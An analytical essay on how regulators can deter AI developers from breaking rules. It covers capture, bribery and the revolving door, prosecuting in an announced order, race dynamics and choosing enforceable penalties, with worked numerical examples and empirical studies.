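Laffont and Tirole prove that Congress loses nothing by using only collusion-proof arrangements, so no bribes are paid in their model. The possibility of bribery still harms the public, because rewards for the agency cost tax money. Congress responds by reducing Φ, for example by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs and paying less as a fixed price. An efficient firm then makes a smaller profit than if it had been unable to influence anyone, but an inefficient firm has less reason to save money. The number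 of corruption cases is therefore a poor measure of the harm from capture.

Laffont and Tirole's model also changes Stigler's picture of an auction that the highest bidder wins. In their model, a group has power over the agency only if it gains when the agency stays silent. Consumers who want the proof to come out have no influence, however well they organise, because a properly paid agency already wants to deliver it. An advocacy group that wants AI developers punished is in much the same position. It may still be useful as a watchdog. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that groups could make the public better off by bringing their own information or checking on the agency, though their model leaves this role out.

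The conditions seem to fit AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, industry knows much more than regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that Congress always pursues the public interest, which they call an oversimplification because lobbyists target legislators too. Their condition is therefore more useful for deciding how to reward an enforcer than for predicting what rule a legislature will pass.

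### What honest reporting has to be worth

In an enforcement case, the proof that an official might hide is evidence of a breach, and the firm's gain from silence is the penalty it avoids. Suppose favours worth 0.3 reach the official for every dollar the firm spends, which is the same as a λ of about 2.3. Let R be everything the official gains by reporting rather than keeping quiet, including a clear conscience and a better chance of promotion. The firm would spend up to F to avoid the penalty, so reporting is safe from collusion if

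R ≥ 0.3F

If the firm's gain from the breach is still 20, raising the penalty from 100 to 200 raises the minimum that reporting has to be worth to the official from 30 to 60. This complicates Becker's advice to combine high penalties with few inspections.

| Penalty F | Share of breaches to punish (g/F) | Value that reporting must have for the official |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 30 |
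| 200 | 0.10 | 60 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 120 |

Amounts in the running case are in millions of dollars, and no civil service gives an official a reason worth $30 million to file a report. In practice, though, a developer would struggle to pass on favours of that size. If the best job it could offer without attracting attention is worth 5 to the official, R needs to be only 5, however large the fine. Bribery is also harder if several people hold the evidence. If any of six officials could report the breach, the firm would have to satisfy all of them, and 30 split six ways is 5 each. Sending every inspection report to a second office at once is therefore a cheap defence.

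If R is too low, the firm faces a smaller penalty than the statute sets. Suppose reporting is worth only 12 to the official. The firm can buy his silence for 40 (12/0.3), so a discovered breach costs it 40 instead of 100. Deterring the firm then requires inspecting every second release instead of every fifth. If R falls below 6, silence costs less than the 20 the firm gains from the breach, and no number of inspections will deter it. Raising the fine to 1,000 would make no difference, as long as the official settles for the lowest offer he would accept.

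He may hold out for more, since he knows what his silence is worth. If he and the firm split the difference between 12 and 30, he receives favours worth 21, which cost the firm 70, so bribery preserves part of the deterrent. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) models a factory that pollutes and an inspector who may take its bribes. The hope of a bribe gives the inspector a reason to look for violations. Mookherjee and Png nevertheless conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate him, and that society does better to pay him properly and eliminate bribery.

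A weak campaign against corruption may only raise what a firm must offer an official to stay silent. Suppose the campaign gives an official who accepts favours an even chance of losing 20. That adds 10 to R, the least he will accept for his silence, and brings it to 22. If he and the firm split the difference, he gets 26, which costs the firm about 87, and the breach stays hidden. He starts reporting only when R passes 30.

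High rewards for reporting might lead an official to threaten honest firms with false reports. Laffont and Tirole rule this out by assuming that nobody can forge the evidence. An AI regulator would need to make forgery nearly impossible, for instance by basing cases on dated test logs that a court can inspect.

### The revolving door

Bribery is rare in most rich countries, and a well-paid job after government service is the more common worry. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that researchers often treat the two as substitutes, since a firm can use either to reward a lenient official. But the hope of a job could also make an official stricter, if employers want people who have shown they can build a case. There is evidence for both effects, all of it from outside AI.

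*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were recruiting, which suggests that examiners weren't simply favouring, and later joining, companies whose technology they admired, since admiration is unlikely to vary with recruitment.

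The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, provides a contrasting case. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The results mostly support the idea that lawyers who hope to move into private practice enforce the law more aggressively, to develop and display their skills. The study also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

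The two results may be compatible. A patent examiner's future employer is often the company whose application he is reviewing, and it benefits directly from a favourable decision. An SEC lawyer usually moves to a law firm, which earns its fees because the SEC is formidable. An AI inspector's incentives would then depend largely on who hires people with his skills. If the main employers are the developers he inspects, he is in the examiner's position, but if many inspectors move to law firms, universities or independent testing companies, their prospects may depend on a reputation for rigour.

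A long ban on working for developers would reduce the temptation but also put off the specialists an agency needs most. Wei and colleagues mention this difficulty and suggest making public careers more attractive through better pay and working conditions. They also suggest training government ethics offices in AI, because one interviewee said these offices don't know the industry well enough to recognise conflicts of interest.

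### Two supervisors for the same banks

Leniency is hard to measure because nobody knows how a perfectly impartial official would have decided. American banking offers a rare comparison. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose the gentler one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to show that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often in states where the gap between the supervisors was wider.

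Agarwal and colleagues found no support for self-interest, including the hope of later jobs, as the cause of this leniency, although it looks like capture because state supervisors are closer to local banks and politicians. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy (a higher L) and, to some extent, had fewer resources (a higher k). The leniency still harmed the public, but a ban on supervisors taking jobs in banks would probably have done little to reduce it.

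An AI regulator could copy the rotation even with only a few developers. If a second public body examined every third release on a schedule fixed in advance, any persistent gap between its findings and the regulator's would soon be visible. A legislature would then know where to start investigating, though the gap alone would not show its cause.

### What interviews and news reports reveal about AI

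Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. Most were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important (of 17) |
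|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Control of information that officials need | 9 |
| Officials' deference to status or technical expertise | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

None of the interviewees thought companies were using private threats. Most also did not believe industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

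The interviews contain little about enforcement, because no authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Some interviewees saw no major problem with the revolving door at the time. Another expected it to grow once rules took effect, perhaps to the scale seen in the defence industry, because a company's fate could depend on how an agency interprets a single line of law.

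Seventeen interviews can show what informed people worry about, but not how often it happens. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and showing them a list of channels may have prompted them to discuss some they would not have raised themselves. When a weak rule follows a company's lobbying, an expert usually can't tell what would have happened without the lobbying.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, relies on published documents instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had built while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences. The team found 249 instances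 of these mechanisms, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters reports.

Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common types involved breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning, for example on copyright and privacy. A company that ignores a privacy law is doing what enforcement is supposed to deter, but the violation is evidence of capture only if the regulator lets it pass because of the industry's influence.

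The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. Lobbying came up in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, so Reuters probably reported it so rarely because private meetings seldom make the news. A regulator that relied on press coverage to monitor influence would miss much of it.

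The labels required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. In one case, a reader had classed a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic pressure on the German government. The team later limited that label to explicit threats and withdrew it in this case. Such discussions make the final labels more consistent, but another team might well have chosen different ones.

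Birhane and colleagues call for treating capture as an emergency, but say their study doesn't measure how far capture has gone or whether any of the mechanisms they list changed a regulatory outcome. The list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

### What it takes to prove capture

According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss complain that few people who allege capture try to establish what caused the policy. Under their definition, an accuser has to say what the public interest required and show that policy or enforcement moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser also has to show that the industry sought this shift and did something that plausibly caused it.

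The public interest is the most disputed part of this. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests starting from what the legislature wrote into law. If a statute requires eight weeks of tests, an enforcer who routinely accepts four is departing from the public interest as the legislature defined it. This approach works less well if the industry helped write the statute.

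The lobbying over California's SB 53 shows how hard the test is to apply. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to carry out the recommendations of an expert group the governor had convened. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. The company said it would have preferred federal rules, and that the bill would make legal duties of practices that it and other developers already followed. OpenAI had written to the governor in August to ask that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. Trade associations opposed the bill.

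Both companies' positions can have innocent and self-interested motives. A firm that already publishes its safety practices may sincerely want everyone to do so, but it also gains if its rivals have to bear the same cost. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this motive in 2024, more than a year before the endorsement. OpenAI's proposal would have spared firms doing the same work twice, but it could also have left California dependent on other authorities to enforce the duties.

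An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, and the legislature removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. A lobbyist against the bill would want this kind of change, but lawmakers might also have removed the requirement to win votes, or because they doubted that auditors chosen and paid by developers would find much. To call this capture, we would need to know who asked for the change, what they offered or threatened, and whether the audits would have been useful. The companies and the bill's author have not answered those questions in their public statements.

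Accusations of capture can also be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues point out that companies sometimes make them when it suits their interests. For instance, a firm that opposes a licensing rule can describe it as a plot by larger competitors.

### Signs of capture and their innocent explanations

Capture also comes in degrees, as Carpenter notes, so a few suspicious decisions don't mean that the whole agency has stopped serving the public. The signs below are reasons to investigate, and each could have an innocent explanation.

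| Sign | Innocent explanation | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors often leave to work for developers | Few other employers need their skills | Did they treat their future employers more gently than their colleagues did? |
| The agency drops cases it could prove | It has too few lawyers | Does it also drop the cheap cases? |
| Large firms get warnings and small firms get fines | Large firms correct mistakes faster | What happened to firms of both sizes after the same breach? |
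| Official guidance repeats a company's wording | The company knows the technology best | Do independent experts support the wording? |
| Industry takes up most of the agency's meetings | Few other groups ask for one | Do decisions change after the meetings, and in whose favour? |
| Managers overrule inspectors who recommend a sanction | The evidence would not survive in court | Do managers also overrule inspectors who recommend leniency? |
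| A second examiner finds more breaches at the same firm | The two bodies have different duties | Does the gap remain when both use the same checklist? |

The comparisons need records that an agency may not keep unless required to. The most useful are the inspector's original recommendation, the name of anyone who changed it, the reason given, and a log of the agency's contacts with the firm. A new AI regulator will handle few cases in its first years, so a large sample won't be available to make up for missing records. It should keep these records from its first inspection, and an outside body such as an audit office should hold a copy.

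## Handling several firms that break the rule at once

Even an honest and determined agency can have too few lawyers to pursue every breach. Suppose the testing rule binds ten developers. Each would gain 20 by skipping the tests and faces a fine of 100. The agency's b is still 33, so it gains 15 from any sanction. It can prove every breach from the firms' logs, but it has the staff to bring only one case a year. If several firms breach, it picks one of them at random.

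| Firms in breach | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 10 |

A firm that breaches alone gains 20 but loses 100, so if all ten firms comply, none wants to breach. If all ten breach, each gains 20 and expects to lose 10, so none wants to comply. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The tipping point is five firms, because breaching becomes profitable once a sixth joins in. If the regulator can bring m cases a year, the tipping point is mF/g, where F is the fine and g is the gain from breaching.

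The outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If a firm thinks each of its nine rivals is more than about 50% likely to break the rule, it does better to break it too, even if the agency and the fine stay the same.

Ferrer (2010), in *Breaking the law when others do*, models this effect for crime in a neighbourhood. Each offender lowers the others' chance of punishment, which explains why people tend to break a law when others do. Ferrer finds that the effect can help or hinder enforcement, depending on how much crime there is. The ten-firm example illustrates a possible reason. If six firms are in breach and one stops, the expected loss for the other five rises to 20, so they stop too. If all ten are in breach and one stops, the expected loss for the rest rises only to 11, so they continue.

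The problem comes from fixed capacity. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) find that multiple equilibria arise naturally when the authorities choose their resources in advance and can't expand them later. An AI regulator is likely to be in that position, since it can't hire and train specialists in the weeks after a wave of breaches.

A larger penalty helps here, unlike in Tsebelis's inspection game, because the agency doesn't cut its capacity when breaches become rarer. A fine of 200 would move the tipping point to ten firms and so remove the bad equilibrium. The capacity to bring a second case each year would have the same effect, and the agency would then have no cases to bring.

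### Prosecuting in an announced order

The agency can also get rid of the bad equilibrium without more money or a higher fine. It numbers the firms from one to ten and announces that it will bring its one case against the lowest-numbered firm in breach. Firm 1 is then certain to lose 100 if it breaches, whatever the others do, so it complies. Firm 2 can predict this and knows it would be the one punished if it breached, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each firm up to firm 10, so all ten comply and the agency never brings its case.

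*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) proves this for taxpayers. If the authority picks at random among those who haven't paid, there are two equilibria, one in which everybody pays and one in which nobody does. If it goes after them in a known order, the only equilibrium is the one in which everybody pays.

The order matters even more if firms can watch each other. The criminologist Mark Kleiman gives an example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). Al decides whether to obey a rule, and Bob decides after seeing what Al did. Obeying costs $10, the penalty is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. Bob does best to copy Al. Al knows this and breaks the rule, since an even chance of losing $15 is better than a certain cost of $10. Bob then breaks it too, so having both obey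 is no longer an equilibrium. Ten developers that release their models one after another would reason the same way if the agency waited for all of them before choosing which one to punish.

If the agency instead always prosecuted whichever firm broke the rule first, no firm would want to go first. Kapon and colleagues mention a similar approach in Operation Ceasefire, an American programme against gang killings. The police publicly prioritised homicides in the order they happened, to discourage gangs from starting the violence.

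### What the order requires

Announcing the order in which it will pursue firms helps the agency conserve prosecutions but not inspections. If firm 1 complies, the agency can still threaten firm 2 with the prosecution it didn't use. But an inspection of firm 1 is used up even if the inspector finds nothing, and firm 2 knows that the inspector was busy. The agency therefore needs another source of proof against every firm, such as logs that all firms must file.

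The agency must also be willing to bring the particular case it has named. If firm 1 has the best lawyers, the agency may prefer an easier win against firm 2, and firm 1 then has nothing to fear. The agency may also become less willing to bring a case as breaches spread. Huckfeldt (1989) argues that as disobedience grows, a state's coercive response must eventually peak and then decline. If ten developers and their customers all protested, and L rose from 8 to 24, the agency would lose 1 by bringing even its single case.

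Some firms may be unable to comply, for instance because they can't find qualified testers in time. Such a firm uses up the agency's case, so the firms behind it can breach without being punished. If each firm has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to comply, the threat still deters every firm in the line that can comply. At 20 per cent, the eighth firm expects to lose 21 by breaching (0.8⁷ × 100) and the ninth only 17, so the last two breach.

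Kapon and colleagues rank taxpayers by how much each is likely to pay relative to the enforcement capacity each is likely to use up. By the same logic, a developer that is almost certain to defy the agency should come last, though many enforcers would find that strange. If it came first, it would use up the only case the agency can bring and leave the other nine firms free to breach, whereas in last place it is the only firm left to prosecute.

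The tenth firm has to reason through ten steps, and Kapon and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments rarely get past two or three. The agency could shorten this reasoning by warning one firm, waiting for it to comply, publishing the result and then warning the next. But if each firm needs eight weeks to run its tests, ten rounds take 80 weeks.

Handling firms in groups is quicker. If the agency gives four firms equal priority, each expects to lose at least 25 by breaching, even if the other three also breach, so all four comply. Three such groups cover the industry in 24 weeks.

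### Simulations of concentrated enforcement

Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, drop the assumption that offenders calculate this carefully. *Crime - punishment simulator*, by a programmer called samil, rebuilds the version of their simulation from Kleiman's book *When Brute Force Fails*. In the simulation, a probation officer supervises a group of offenders and can punish at most eight violators a week. Each probationer starts with some probability of breaking the rules, which rises whenever he gets away with a violation and falls whenever the officer punishes him.

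Kleiman and Kilmer compare spreading punishment evenly with concentrating it on a few people until they comply, then moving on to others. Concentrating it can tip the group from many violations to few with less punishment than spreading it evenly, especially if warnings come first.

Suppose ten firms are all in breach and each releases one model a year. If the agency picks its case at random, it fines one firm every year and none of them stops. If it instead fines one firm without warning and will fine that firm first if it breaks the rule again, the firm complies from then on and the agency can turn to the next. It imposes ten fines over ten years and then no more. If it warns each firm first, it may not have to impose any.

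These results depend on offenders learning from punishment as the simulation assumes. They also support adding enforcement capacity temporarily. Kleiman argues that a short-lived increase can have a lasting effect if it tips the group into compliance, so an AI regulator might benefit from borrowing a team of lawyers for a year.

### HOPE probation and its replication

Kleiman cited a probation programme in Hawaii as a sign that the idea could work in practice. Under ordinary probation, the authorities often tolerated several violations and then sent the offender to prison, sometimes for years. Judge Steven Alm started the programme, called HOPE, in 2004. A judge warned probationers at the outset, drug tests came at random, and every violation led to a hearing and usually a short stay in jail.

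*Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports that after one year, the share of probationers with a new arrest was 26 percentage points lower under HOPE than under ordinary probation. Positive drug tests were 33 points lower and missed appointments 14 points lower. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance puts the fall in arrests at 55 per cent and the fall in days behind bars at 48 per cent. A longer follow-up, however, found no significant difference in the share of people facing a new charge (42 per cent against 47), although the courts revoked probation about half as often.

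Lattimore and colleagues then tested HOPE in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, randomly assigning 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation.

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

Overall, none of these differences was large enough to count as an effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates such programmes, reports one worse result for HOPE probationers, who averaged 0.5 new convictions each, against 0.3 in the comparison group. HOPE also cost more. Poor execution probably doesn't explain the results, because the four sites followed the model well, though they struggled to hold hearings within three days. Alm objected that HOPE was meant to support a strong rehabilitation programme, but Lattimore and colleagues replied that the sites already offered services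 such as referrals to treatment.

The replication also contradicts the prediction that a convincing threat rarely has to be carried out. HOPE probationers went to jail more often and for more days in total than the others, partly because the authorities caught more violations by testing them for drugs over five times as often. Yet they missed fewer appointments with their probation officers, and fewer of them failed the researchers' own drug tests. HOPE seems to have improved compliance with some of the conditions it monitored without reducing crime. An AI regulator mainly wants compliance with the rule it monitors, so the replication is somewhat less discouraging than its finding on crime.

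Neither trial tested an announced order, because HOPE promised to punish every violation. Probationers also differ from AI developers. Many are addicted to drugs, which makes a threat less effective than it would be against a company that can weigh a fine against a release date. But a threat against a probationer is easier to carry out, because a judge can jail them within days and with little political risk, while a developer can fight a fine for years.

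### An announced order in Lima

Kapon and colleagues ran a more direct test with Jesús María, a fairly wealthy district of Lima. 13,432 of its property owners were late with their taxes in April 2021. The district could easily send thousands of legal notices, but it could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts a month.

The district handled half of the owners as usual, threatening most of them at once and later seizing money mainly from the biggest debtors. It ranked the other half and told the first 400 that it would seize their money by a set date, on average six weeks away. Whenever some of them paid, others moved up the ranking. The district told the next 400 that their turn would come within 12 weeks, and told the rest only that they could move up at any time.

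Over five months, the district seized money 533 times from the half under the new system and 531 times from the half under the old one. The ranked owners paid 9.2 per cent more, or 7.5 per cent more after correcting for a few very large payments. They also received about a third as many notices and other legal letters.

This is good evidence that focused threats make better use of a fixed enforcement capacity, but it doesn't show an industry moving from widespread violations to widespread compliance. About 70 per cent of the district's taxpayers were never late. The district had also refused all tax amnesties for two years, so its threats were already fairly believable.

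Most of the effect came from the threat with a near deadline. Owners in the second group paid only slightly sooner than they otherwise would have, and those at the back paid slightly later. This suggests that few owners inferred that the groups ahead of them would pay and that the threat would then reach them. An AI regulator should therefore expect to work through its list one group at a time, instead of publishing it and waiting for firms further down to comply in advance.

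### How a race spreads breaches

In the examples so far, g stays at 20 whatever the other firms do. But in a race to market, a developer that runs its tests while rivals skip theirs may lose customers to them. Suppose each rival's breach adds 2 to a firm's gain from breaching. The fourth firm then gains 26 against an expected loss of 25, so the tipping point comes after three firms instead of five. If all ten breach, each gains 38, and the agency would need to bring four cases a year instead of two to rule out that outcome.

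An announced order still works, because the first firm in line would lose 100 to gain at most 38. But the first groups can now have no more than two firms. In a group of four, each might expect to lose only 25.

People seem to respond to rivals in this way, at least in a laboratory game. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a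 maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment.

In a planned comparison of the 60 and 90 per cent treatments, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how often people chose the unsafe option. A participant's general attitude to risk did not predict that choice either, but the rival's last move did. Among participants who were level with their rival and had played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the probability of choosing unsafe development from 50 to about 65 per cent.

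The effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for a player one step behind (p = 0.048), but this difference was not statistically significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among participants who had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated odds were slightly lower for those one step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan any of these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

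An unsafe choice also earned an extra 1.4 in each round, whatever the rival did. A rival's unsafe move could therefore raise g only by changing the contest for the prize, and some participants may have been copying or retaliating. The game supports the idea that breaches spread, but it had no regulator, so it can't show whether an announced order would stop them.

It also does not show what happens with more than two competitors. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in groups of up to five. The effect of group size varied by model, and some models that could recite the rules lost track of the race.

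### Signs that a rule is tipping

An agency at full capacity imposes the same number of sanctions whether three firms are in breach or ten, so the share of proven breaches that end in a sanction is a better warning sign than the number of sanctions. If that share falls while the agency stays just as busy, each firm in breach is less likely to be sanctioned.

The timing of breaches also helps show why firms broke the rule. If several firms miss a test in the same month, the test may have become harder or the testers may be overbooked. If they miss it one after another, each soon after a rival's early release, they are probably responding to each other. A breach deserves special attention if the firm had always complied before, or if it defends itself by pointing to its competitors instead of denying the facts.

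The agency gains a lot by acting at this stage. With six firms in breach and g back at 20, it has to stop only one for the rest to stop too, but with all ten in breach it has to stop five. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about illegal cigarettes. When the rewards of breaking the law rise, enforcement is more effective before the market has grown than after.

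One visible case can also lead other firms to comply, as the fines on paper mills did. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Rincke and Traxler, 2009) studied television licence fees, using snowfall to separate the effect of inspections from other local differences. For every three households that inspectors caught, one more household nearby started to pay.

### Is it fair to single out one firm?

The firm first in line can reasonably complain that the agency has told it alone to expect a fine, when nine others may be doing the same thing. If that firm complies first, it may also lose customers to rivals that are still skipping their tests. A captured agency could protect a favoured company by placing it last in line.

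A random draw gives all ten firms the same chance of being punished, but it leaves nine unpunished. If the announced order works, all ten obey the same rule and none pays a fine. The complaint about unfairness is therefore strongest while the agency is still working through the order, which is another reason to move quickly and to use groups. The agency could also offer the first firms a short extension if their rivals have not yet been warned, though each extension gives the remaining firms more time to break the rule.

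A simple public criterion would remove much of the suspicion that the regulator picks favourites. In Kapon and colleagues' simulations, ranking owners by the amount they owed instead of by a statistical score raised slightly more money, though the district had to seize funds more often. An AI regulator could rank developers by the number of people who use their models, since an untested model probably does more harm if more people use it. But the company with the most lawyers and political friends would then rank first. If the regulator would not dare to prosecute that company, it would do better to set the order by a public lottery.

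## Choosing a penalty the regulator will use and the firm will feel

A regulator's willingness to prosecute its largest developer depends partly on the size of the fine, because a bigger fine usually brings more protest. Suppose L is 8 per cent of the fine, so L is still 8 when the fine is 100. As in the earlier examples, b is 33, k is 10 and the firm gains 20 by skipping its tests. Suppose also that 40 per cent of breaches are punished, so p is 0.4.

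The firm complies if 0.4F is at least 20, which means a fine of 50 or more. The agency goes ahead only if 33 − 10 − 0.08F is not negative, which means a fine of 287.5 or less. The penalty therefore has a usable range:

g/p ≤ F ≤ (b − k)/a

where a is the political and economic cost to the agency of each dollar of the fine. Below 50 the firm treats the fine as a business expense, and above 287.5 the agency drops the case.

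An agency that can choose the size of a fine has a reason to choose a small one, because in this example b doesn't grow with the fine. A legal minimum of 50 may therefore deter firms more than a high maximum would. The maximum fines in AI laws matter to a firm only where the agency would be willing to impose more.

### Lawyers and delay

The range narrows if the firm contests the penalty. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, surveys models in which firms can spend money to do this. In one of them, a higher fine can lead to more illegal dumping because it gives firms more reason to spend on lawyers. The agency's legal costs may also rise with the fine. If k is 5 + 0.05F, it is still 10 for a fine of 100, but the highest fine the agency would impose falls from 287.5 to about 215.

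Appeals also postpone payment. Suppose k is 10 again, but the fine arrives after four years and the firm discounts future money at 25 per cent a year, as a fast-growing company might. Each dollar of the fine then costs the firm only 41 cents in today's money, and the lowest fine that deters rises to 50 × 1.25⁴, or about 122. The agency also waits for its benefit. If it discounts at 5 per cent and bears its costs at the start, b is worth only 27, and the highest fine it would impose is about 214. With a delay of six years, the lowest fine that deters is higher than the highest fine the agency would impose, so no fine works.

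A court could undo most of this by making the firm deposit the fine before it appeals. Charging interest from the date of the breach helps less. At 5 per cent a year, the lowest fine that deters the firm is still about 100.

### Firms that cannot pay

If the firm can pay only 30, it expects to lose at most 0.4 × 30 = 12, which is less than the 20 it gains. No fine deters it, since a fine of 250 has the same effect as a fine of 30. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this difficulty for accidents. A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay all that it legally owes, and parties that can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care.

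The largest AI developers could probably pay most fines, so the problem mainly concerns start-ups and subsidiaries. Heyes describes research by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found evidence that American companies put their environmentally riskiest work into wholly owned subsidiaries with few assets. A large AI developer could likewise put a risky training run into a subsidiary that owns little and rents its computers, to avoid paying fines. The statute can prevent this by making the parent company liable.

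The law could require an independent start-up to hold a minimum level of assets. In the example, a firm with at least 50 could pay a fine large enough to deter it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a requirement may keep out firms with low assets that ought to be in the market. He also considers compulsory insurance, which tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, but weakens their incentive to be careful if insurers can't. An insurer that didn't see developers' test logs would have to charge careful and careless developers the same premium.

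Without either remedy, the agency would have to punish two breaches in three (20/30) to deter a firm that has only 30.

### Firms the state depends on

Some developers could pay a large fine but are too useful to punish. Suppose a firm runs software in the state's hospitals and helps defend the state's computer networks, and that any sanction against the firm, large or small, costs the agency an extra 15. The highest usable fine then falls from 287.5 to 100. If the extra cost is 20, it falls to 37.5, which is too small to deter the firm.

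*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) explains why this extra cost might be high. It argues that advanced AI gives a country military and intelligence advantages, and that doctors, farmers, software developers and others who benefit from the technology would resist restraint. It addresses lasting limits on AI development, so its argument applies better to a long restriction than to a single fine.

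A fine at least leaves the service running, as long as it doesn't bankrupt the firm. The state can also reduce the harm a penalty would cause by keeping a second supplier ready, before any breach, to take over within weeks. The firm's threat to stop serving hospitals is then much less frightening. This is easiest to set up when the state signs the first contract, since replacing a supplier becomes harder once staff and other software rely on it.

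### Firms that can leave

A foreign developer may have plenty of money but keep it abroad. Suppose it owns nothing in the country and its future profits there are worth 30. If the agency fined it 100, the developer would leave and lose only 30. As with the start-up, the agency can't threaten it with a large enough loss.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that researchers have often treated defendants who can't be caught and defendants who can't pay as the same problem. The two problems need different remedies. If half of all developers disappeared for reasons unrelated to the fine, p would fall to 0.2, and the agency could compensate by raising the fine to 100. But if developers disappear because of the fine, raising it makes them more likely to disappear.

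Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer write in *Global AI Governance* that only a handful of states have enough power to enforce their digital rules abroad. They advise the others to form coalitions and shape the international technical standards that developers must meet to enter large markets. In the example, two countries with markets worth 30 each could together threaten a loss of 60, enough to deter the developer. But the developer would have to believe that both countries would exclude it, and each would be tempted to keep the service and let the other exclude the developer.

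Hacker and colleagues are more hopeful about enforcing rules on local businesses that adapt foreign models, because a state can sanction them without help from abroad. An agency that cannot reach the developer might therefore order these businesses to stop using its model. The developer's customers would then bear part of the punishment for its breach.

### Breaches that win a lasting lead

A firm that breaks a compute rule may get ahead of its rivals and stay ahead after paying the fine. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking companies would slow AI development to a safe pace without government help. Each company chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full race), and safety research advances at a fixed speed in between. Once the more advanced company's models get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would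 permanently end their profits.

The companies can agree to develop AI at the same pace as safety research. But each sees what the other has built only after a lag, when the other deploys it. A company that finds the other has cheated then develops at full speed too. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the lag is one year, the cheating company gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work. It keeps that lead because both companies then move at the same speed.

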